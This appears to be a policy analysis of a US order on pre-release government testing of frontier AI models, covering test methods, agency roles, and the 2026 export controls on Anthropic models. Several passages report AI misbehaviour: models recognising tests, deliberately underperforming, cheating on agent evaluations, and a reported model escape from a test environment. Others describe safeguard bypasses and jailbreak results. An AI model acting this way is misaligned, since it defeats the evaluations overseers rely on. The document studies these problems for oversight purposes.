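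Confidentiality protects the test results as well as the model. A report that describes how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and news of a launch date could move share prices. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold them from the public. The senators wanted to know how the government records the changes it asks companies to make to their models, including informal requests. A nondisclosure clause could reasonably protect a company's secrets, but it would be much harder to defend if it also hid the government's requests from Congress.

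The word "use" in the order may be the most important on the list, because it suggests a limit on what agencies may do with a model they receive for testing. Without such a limit, the NSA could also use the test copy for espionage without paying for it. A company could insist that agencies use the model only for evaluation and delete any copies afterwards. It should put these terms in a separate binding contract, since EO 14409 gives companies no rights enforceable against the government.

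### A release calendar

The order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", the organizations that get it ahead of the public. Much of the reporting instead defines the period relative to the public release. Forlini, for example, writes of up to 30 days before public release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking for previews before models reach the public.

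The difference depends on how long the partners have the model before the public does. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group on June 26, 13 days before its public launch. If the government had a full 30-day window before a similar preview, its access would begin 43 days before the public launch.

The calendar below applies this to an imaginary model that launches publicly on March 16, 2027. The two January dates are assumptions, because the order doesn't specify how long the first steps should take.

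| Date in 2027 | Days before public launch | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | 71 | The developer asks whether the model is covered |
| January 20 | 55 | The government answers yes, and both sides agree on terms |
| February 1 | 43 | The government gets access |
| March 3 | 13 | Trusted partners get access |
| March 16 | 0 | The public gets access |

If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, the government would get the model only on February 14, which is 17 days before the partners rather than 30. The shorter lead matters because the partners' computers are outside the government's control, and each additional organization with access gives someone another place to steal or misuse the model.

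The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could offer ten and still comply. It doesn't cover a developer that skips the partners and releases directly to the public. In that case, it would be natural to count back from the public launch, since that would be the first outside release.

The order does not require the developer to wait for a favorable result on March 3. When the window ends, the developer can give the model to its partners even if the testers have not finished. De Mooy wants the framework to make release the explicit default and to name the legal authority for any further delay. Given the past export controls on Anthropic's models, a developer might still choose to check with officials first.

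If a company delays a release, the order doesn't specify whether the testers lose access after their 30 days, keep it until the new date or have to ask again. Suppose that on March 1 the developer finds a fault in its billing system and postpones the partner release by two weeks, from March 3 to March 17. The testers will have had their 30 days by March 3. A company with a CAISI agreement could let the center continue under it, but other companies would need a new arrangement.

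#### When the model changes during the window

Developers usually keep changing a model during the last 43 days before launch. They continue training it, adjust its safeguards and connect it to new tools, so the reviewed version can differ from the released one. The preference for nearly finished models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Suppose the developer finishes another round of training on February 20, and the new version is noticeably better at writing attack code. The testers have spent 19 days on a model that nobody will release, and 11 days remain before the partners get the new one. If the review window doesn't change, the testers have to repeat a month's work in a little over a third of the time. If the window restarts, the partner release moves to March 22 and the public launch to April 4. A developer facing a 19-day delay for every improvement would soon start holding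 improvements back until the review was over, and the government would then have approved a weaker model than the one on sale.

It would be better to treat changes according to what they affect. If the developer changed only the model's refusals, the earlier findings about its abilities would still hold, provided the testers had used a version without safeguards. They would need to repeat only the safeguard tests. New training, or a tool that lets the model run programs on its own, could change its abilities. The testers could then rerun a sample of the hardest hacking tasks, which might take a few days, and extend the window only if the new version did clearly better than the old one.

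For this to work, the developer has to tell the testers about the change. The terms of access could require it to do so within a day or two and to supply both versions for direct comparison. The same duty could continue after launch, since an update in May could add an ability that the testers looked for in February and didn't find.

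## Testing a model: which agency examines which risk

Examiners give a model dangerous tasks under controlled conditions and compare its results with those of earlier models. Several agencies divide this work roughly by expertise. The NSA and CAISI test for hacking ability, the Energy Department examines nuclear risks, and CAISI leads the unclassified tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons. Under EO 14409, however, whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability.

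### A test from set-up to report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on an open model from a Beijing company, is the most detailed recent account of the center's methods.

The examiners downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on the center's own cloud servers. A badly configured model looks weaker than it is, so they first checked that they could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. They accessed the American models in the comparison through the online services that customers use.

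For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the filters switched off but the trained refusals still in place. Someone who stole the models and removed the refusals too might therefore get more out of them than CAISI did. CAISI's unpublished reviews may go further, since developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards.

The next type of test uses automated tasks, which a computer can run and mark in large numbers. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit,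 compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Experts then try to get better results from the model than the standard instructions did, a process called elicitation. They reword requests, supply better tools and help the model past the point where it got stuck. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A skilled hacker with a week to work could presumably improve the model's performance on an attack by much more.

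CAISI's automated biology test for GLM-5.2 also left it to experts to judge whether the model's answers were correct. The test measured only how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, so a fluent answer that would ruin the experiment counted the same as a correct one.

CAISI compares models across different tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales the scores so that an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

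In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. A single score can hide the fact that a model is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking, and for GLM-5.2 the center calculated a separate score for cyber tasks.

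Finally, the examiners report their findings and how far they apply. The GLM-5.2 report describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because CAISI tested only what users could achieve by rewording their requests, while anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its refusals.

### Who examines what

EO 14409 doesn't assign nuclear, chemical or biological tests to anyone. The division of labor in the table comes mostly from older arrangements and from where the experts work.

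| Danger | What examiners want to know | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can the model find flaws, write attack code or take over a network? | NSA for classified tests, CAISI for unclassified ones, CISA for knowledge of the systems that attackers target |
| Nuclear weapons | Can it reveal or work out secret design information? | Energy Department, through its nuclear security agency and laboratories |
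| Chemical and biological weapons | Can it help someone make or spread a dangerous substance or germ? | CAISI, with the Energy Department, Homeland Security and health agencies |
| Loss of human control | Does it evade monitoring, exceed its instructions or break out of a test? | CAISI, mostly by default |

CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, according to its own description of its job, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also supposed to work with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. For hacking, whether CAISI or the NSA runs a test therefore depends on whether the test is classified. The same model could easily go through both agencies' tests.

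Loss of human control gets the lowest priority of these risks. It means that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, as opposed to helping a criminal who asks. CAISI is the natural examiner, since it has an AI safety head and a team for testing agents, but the page doesn't list this risk among its priorities. Recent incidents suggest that it should. One is the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face. Another is the reported escape of Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, from a test environment onto the open internet in August. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports of the escape in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

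#### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Commerce Department announced the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce in November 2024, with members from Defense (including the NSA), Energy and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI became its chair.

According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. In a chemistry test, for example, CAISI's engineers could run the model, using their knowledge of how to get direct answers from it. A chemist from a Department of Energy laboratory, who may know from secret work which steps are hard, could judge whether the model's recipe would produce a nerve agent.

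The taskforce lets agencies share staff, but it has no evident power over those agencies. EO 14409 doesn't mention the taskforce, so the NSA can build its classified benchmark without it. That would be a waste, because the taskforce already connects the NSA with the people who test for the dangers its benchmark doesn't cover.

#### What a threshold for hacking leaves out

The order wouldn't cover a model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but is no better at hacking than its competitors. The developer would have no reason to offer 30 days of early access, and the NSA Director would have nothing to determine. CAISI could still examine the model for biological risk if the developer has a testing agreement and chooses to offer the model. The unpublished framework may be broader than the order.

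One practical reason to start with hacking is that a computer can verify in seconds that an attack worked, whereas a proper test of biological uplift needs people in a laboratory. The spring's emergency was also about software flaws. But how easily a danger can be measured has little to do with how bad it would be, and an epidemic could be much worse than a computer break-in. The order could at least have let CAISI or the Energy Department nominate a model for coverage on grounds other than hacking.

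The classified benchmark has another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models first. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't rely on developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to contradict OpenAI than the NSA Director, though their assessments would still be a worthwhile check.

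### What the tests have found

In late 2024, before it became CAISI, the center and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, jointly tested two unreleased American models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They assessed the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published their findings once the models were public. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. Those scores are now dated, but the procedure of testing before release and publishing afterward worked.

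The public can read only a few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations, and the published ones from 2025 and 2026 concern Chinese models that were already available to users. The main ones are NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

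| Published | Model | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | With a common trick for getting around refusals, the most secure one answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Solved 40% of a set of hacking exercises, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models |
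| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability like that of a US model from December 2025, hacking ability like that of one from February 2026 |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Got through 17 of 32 steps of a network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of why a government tester is useful. DeepSeek's own figures showed its model matching American models that were about two months old, but CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. A customer who read only the company's report would have thought the model much closer to the frontier. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on their answers.

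GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, so the July report implies a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking. This suggests the Chinese developers are catching up, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

The reports also served a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the first one made clear that "American AI dominates". The measurements look sound, and CAISI explains how it made them. But a testing center that publishes only on foreign competitors will look as if it exists partly to promote American AI, however careful its staff are.

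#### A simulated attack on a company network

The most informative hacking test is a cyber range, a copy of a network in which the model must carry out a whole attack without help. The British institute uses a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and 32 steps. A human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones", doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Soon afterwards GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten, according to Digital Today. No model had by then broken through a second range, which imitates industrial control systems. By July, UK AISI and CAISI reported, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 finished it once.

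That is fast progress, but the range is easier than most real targets. It has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers ensured there was a route through the network. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems if someone gives it a way in. Many hospitals and town governments fit that description, but a large bank probably doesn't.

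#### Nuclear and chemical tests

Little is public about testing models for nuclear risks, because the questions can be secret. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. It was right 96% of the time in early tests. Government experts supplied the warning signs, and Anthropic turned them into a filter it could run on its own service without handling weapon designs. Other developers could copy this arrangement.

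FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026 that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Its 600 questions concern procedures that could produce either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tried the test on roughly 30 frontier models. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

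More worryingly, models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. This result is evidence of poor judgment more than of dangerous knowledge. DualChem tests only written answers, so it can't show that a novice who followed them would produce anything.

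### How a test can mislead

The simplest way to miss a dangerous ability is to stop testing too early. If a model completes an attack once in ten attempts on average, examiners who try ten times will see no success about 35% of the time, and those who try 30 times will see none about 4% of the time. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of its ten attempts, so with slightly worse luck the testers would have reported that it couldn't.

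More attempts take more time and computing. Each attempt at "The Last Ones" can use up to 100 million tokens, so ten can use a billion. A criminal who needs only one success can keep trying for months, but the order gives reviewers at most 30 days. The Congressional Research Service was right to worry that this may be too short.

Practical obstacles also limit what a test covers. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 before releasing its files, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, which does not measure skills like guessing passwords, and warned that the score was less certain than other models' scores.

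Weak elicitation has the same effect as too little time. When examiners give a model poor tools, the results reflect the examiners' limits as well as the model's. Even routine differences in set-up can change scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 17 report and 24% in the joint report six days later, so a 22% threshold would have flagged it only in the joint report.

A test can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the questions in training or may find a shortcut to the right answer. CAISI's research post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* discusses this problem. For example, an agent with internet access may look up someone else's solution to a hacking exercise, so the score measures its ability to search rather than to hack. Examiners can often catch this by reading the record of what the agent did, but that takes a lot of staff time.

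The hardest problem is that a model can recognize a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, examiners can learn little from its good behavior there about how it will behave after release. A model could also deliberately do badly on a hacking task. CAISI's test for hijacked agents uses invented emails and calendars, which a capable model might notice are fake. More realistic environments would help, as would comparing a model's behavior in tests with records of its real use, but only the developer has those records.

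Because of these problems, reviewers should treat a low score with more suspicion than a high one, especially when the developer's launch date is close. A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can do so, but if it fails, it may be incapable, or the examiners may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

### Why company reports credit the British

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. It concluded that the British have been better at this work.

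CAISI could have found just as much without disclosing it. It kept testing frontier models through the summer, according to Transformer's sources, and some of its work is classified. But the halt in its public reports can't easily explain the gap. The halt became public on June 9, the same day Anthropic published its card, and as described it applied to CAISI's reports, not to what companies wrote in their own.

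Companies have credited CAISI before. In September 2025 OpenAI said the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the user's session, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This shows that CAISI's staff can find serious problems, and that neither CAISI nor OpenAI then thought it impossible to tell the public about them.

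A more ordinary explanation is that the British institute has several times as much money and staff, so it can spend weeks looking for ways around one model's safeguards. The two organizations also do somewhat different work. CAISI's published reports mostly contain capability scores, which wouldn't appear in a list of vulnerabilities even if they were alarming.

Secrecy probably explains some of the difference, and resources much of the rest. Transformer's comparison covers two cards from two companies and predates the models that both released in September, so it can't establish that the British are more skilled. It does show that they have more public results, which a center that wants Congress to double its budget shouldn't ignore.

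### The halt in publishing

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out EO 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Testing continued during the pause.

The halt was not complete, since the center's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July. The administration may have exempted Chinese models, or it may have lifted the halt for a few weeks. The center seems to have published no assessments since then. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and late that month the center's web page still featured the July report on GLM-5.2 as news. Scale published DualChem itself.

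Members of both parties objected. In a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and work with the NSA. On August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify blocking the reports and to explain why Commerce had removed information about its testing agreements from its website. He requested a reply by September 1, but no public answer appears to have followed.

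Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer publishes on censorship in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had asked it to study. In 2025 the center reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. It also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, and neither does the May 1 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so this change started before the June halt and probably has a different cause. A small center could reasonably decide that hacking matters more, but it should state that decision publicly.

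Budd argues that publishing has practical benefits. Other researchers can build on the work, and businesses can avoid an insecure model. A hospital choosing software, for example, would want to know which models obey malicious instructions hidden in emails. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes that can survive for years in a secret report. If CAISI's set-up wrongly made a model look weak, its developer or a graduate student might notice.

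There are good reasons to withhold some results. A full report could help attackers. It could also reveal test questions, which lose their value once developers can train on them. Scale withheld DualChem's data for that reason. Companies might also give CAISI fewer unreleased models if they expected unfavorable results to be published on launch day, and that risk matters a great deal while reviews are voluntary.

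These are arguments for editing and delaying reports, not for stopping them. CAISI already knows how to do this. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores and methods but not the sensitive biology questions, and its software test remains private. For American models, the center could publish a similar report after the developer has released the model and fixed the reported flaws, much as it did with o1 in 2024.

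## From test results to a release decision

Neither CAISI nor the NSA can order a developer to hold back a model that shows alarming capabilities in a review. They can only report it to officials with other powers. Those officials intervened twice in the summer of 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models already in use, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Both interventions came before the agencies had finished the voluntary framework, so they can't show how well it works, but they are the best public evidence of who acts on a worrying finding and how.

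### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

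In the weeks before the launch, federal testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, according to Transformer.

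Then researchers at Amazon found a narrower way around the safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about 24 hours.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before the company gave any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and made no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department threatened the company with criminal charges, according to Bloomberg's account, relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026)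 by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

Americans were still formally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. With a longer deadline, it might have been able to keep them available to some verified American customers.

#### How serious was the finding?

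Anthropic thought the security concern was minor. It says the letter gave no details of it and that officials offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities this way and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same material to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, cites a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked the questions any defender would ask.

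Anthropic had a large financial interest in this conclusion, but its test is easy to describe and others could repeat it. If the result is right, the shutdown barely hindered attackers, who could have used another model. The government may have feared that a trick that worked on easy flaws would also work on hard ones. That fear would be reasonable, but officials don't appear to have published evidence for it.

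In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI played a peripheral role, or with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the later ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have found that the underlying model was very good at hacking and that its safeguards were hard to break, in which case Kessler could cite the first result and Anthropic the second. CAISI's report isn't public, so outsiders can't check this.

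#### Who decided, and how the controls ended

The decision was formally Lutnick's. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that Bessent, Kessler, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and three White House aides also took part in the discussions. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off on this kind of letter, although they review ordinary export license applications.

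Bessent reportedly received Amazon's warning. He later joined Susie Wiles, then the president's chief of staff, in pressing Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

Two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They wanted to know, among other things, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order, whether other models had the same ability, and who could decide to restore access.

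Lutnick eased the controls on June 26. Reddie (2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of the model, came back before Fable. The order is understandable because officials could vet a short list of Mythos users but had to rely on Fable's safeguards to limit what the general public could do.

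Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Fable passes the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming work than before.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In a letter that Reuters saw, he explained that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reported. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to some future models, assign staff to help the examiners and supply "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The timing of that last offer was awkward because Anthropic had just needed the government's consent to sell its product.

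Sources differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days because they use different end dates. The controls were in force for 18 days, from June 12 to June 30. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1, after 19 days. The partners on Lutnick's list regained access to Mythos after 14 days.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been talking to the administration about GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to release the model to only a small group at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

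On June 24 Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. The source attributed the intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

The limited preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick let some organizations back into Mythos. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of participants at around 20. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI says only, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the government had to clear customers first, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says officials approved them one at a time. If these reports are right, officials could veto a customer, a much greater power than receiving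 a list.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that this sort of government process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from network defenders and others. Its own tests had found that Sol could spot flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack without human help.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source confirmed to Axios on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead. Axios published the news on July 8, and the model went on general sale on July 9.

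The White House disputed the report. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But OpenAI had said that it received a green light from the government, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during discussions with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials. He did not describe any of them, so it's impossible to judge whether the delay made the model safer.

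The administration was also inconsistent. On June 22, four days before the preview, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the model rivaled Mythos and met far less political resistance. Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it to a small group of defenders, so the fact that OpenAI aimed its model at security companies and researchers may not explain why officials seemed less worried about it.

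There seems to be no comparable public account of the government's part in later launches, such as those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders may never learn whether officials treated either model as covered or asked for changes. A developer may start with a small group of customers to find faults before millions of people use the model, rather than because officials asked it to. OpenAI said one of its own reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages was uncertainty about the model's abilities.

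### The legal tools

The government used two tools in these cases and has others, but none gives an agency a general power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

| Tool | What officials can do with it | Use against a frontier developer | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a license before foreigners get a controlled item | Anthropic, June 12 to 30, 2026 | No ruling, because the plaintiff dropped its suit |
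| Supply-chain designation | Exclude a company from government work | Anthropic, in early 2026 | A district judge ruled against it on August 27; a related case was still pending the next day |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | No known use to restrict a model | Untested for access to a model |
| Request | Ask a company to delay or limit a release | OpenAI, June 2026 | No known case |

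#### Export controls

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce notifies one company that it now needs a license for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter cites two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

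The main legal difficulty is that Fable's users receive only answers to their requests, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The export rules treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses doubt that a model's answer counts as a release.

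Commerce's past positions make its case harder to argue. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export if the customers didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it can't do so now.

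Commerce could reply that access eventually gives the technology away through distillation, since a foreign company could train a copy on the model's answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can work out, with much effort, a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good but not decisive, because a court could think that distilling a powerful model is much easier or more dangerous than recovering source code.

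*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible. According to the Harvard essay, Rozenshtein has also suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items, such as weapons. This theory would support limits on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

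The letter was also much broader than its second legal ground, the military-intelligence rule. That rule concerns particular countries, but the letter's license requirement applied to foreigners from every country, so a Canadian lawyer needed permission just as a Russian intelligence officer did.

The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters need no interagency sign-off. That may resolve the question under the military-intelligence rule, but it doesn't clearly resolve it under the act.

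Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "existential" harm. Legion dropped the suit once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge therefore ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce can argue again that it is.

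#### Supply-chain designations

The Pentagon used a different tool against Anthropic earlier in the year, labeling it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such a label puts financial pressure on a company, which can lose government business and defense contractors, but it doesn't stop the public from using a dangerous model.

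On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She found an "empty invocation of national security" and noted that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with the company after calling it a risk.

The day after the ruling, a narrower case was still before the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That case is about a second rule that the Pentagon used for the same purpose. The appeals court had earlier declined to suspend the measure while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk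 of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

Lin's ruling did not concern export controls, but a developer facing them could make a similar constitutional argument if it could show that officials restricted its model to punish its opinions. Rasser thinks an objective observer could see personal animosity behind the June letter. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration's allies have denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. No court has ruled on the motive.

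#### Emergency powers and requests

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It applies to services as well as goods, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers count as such. The Harvard essay considers this route even shakier than export controls. It also examines a 2019 emergency order on technology supply chains, which fits poorly because it targeted risky imports from foreign adversaries.

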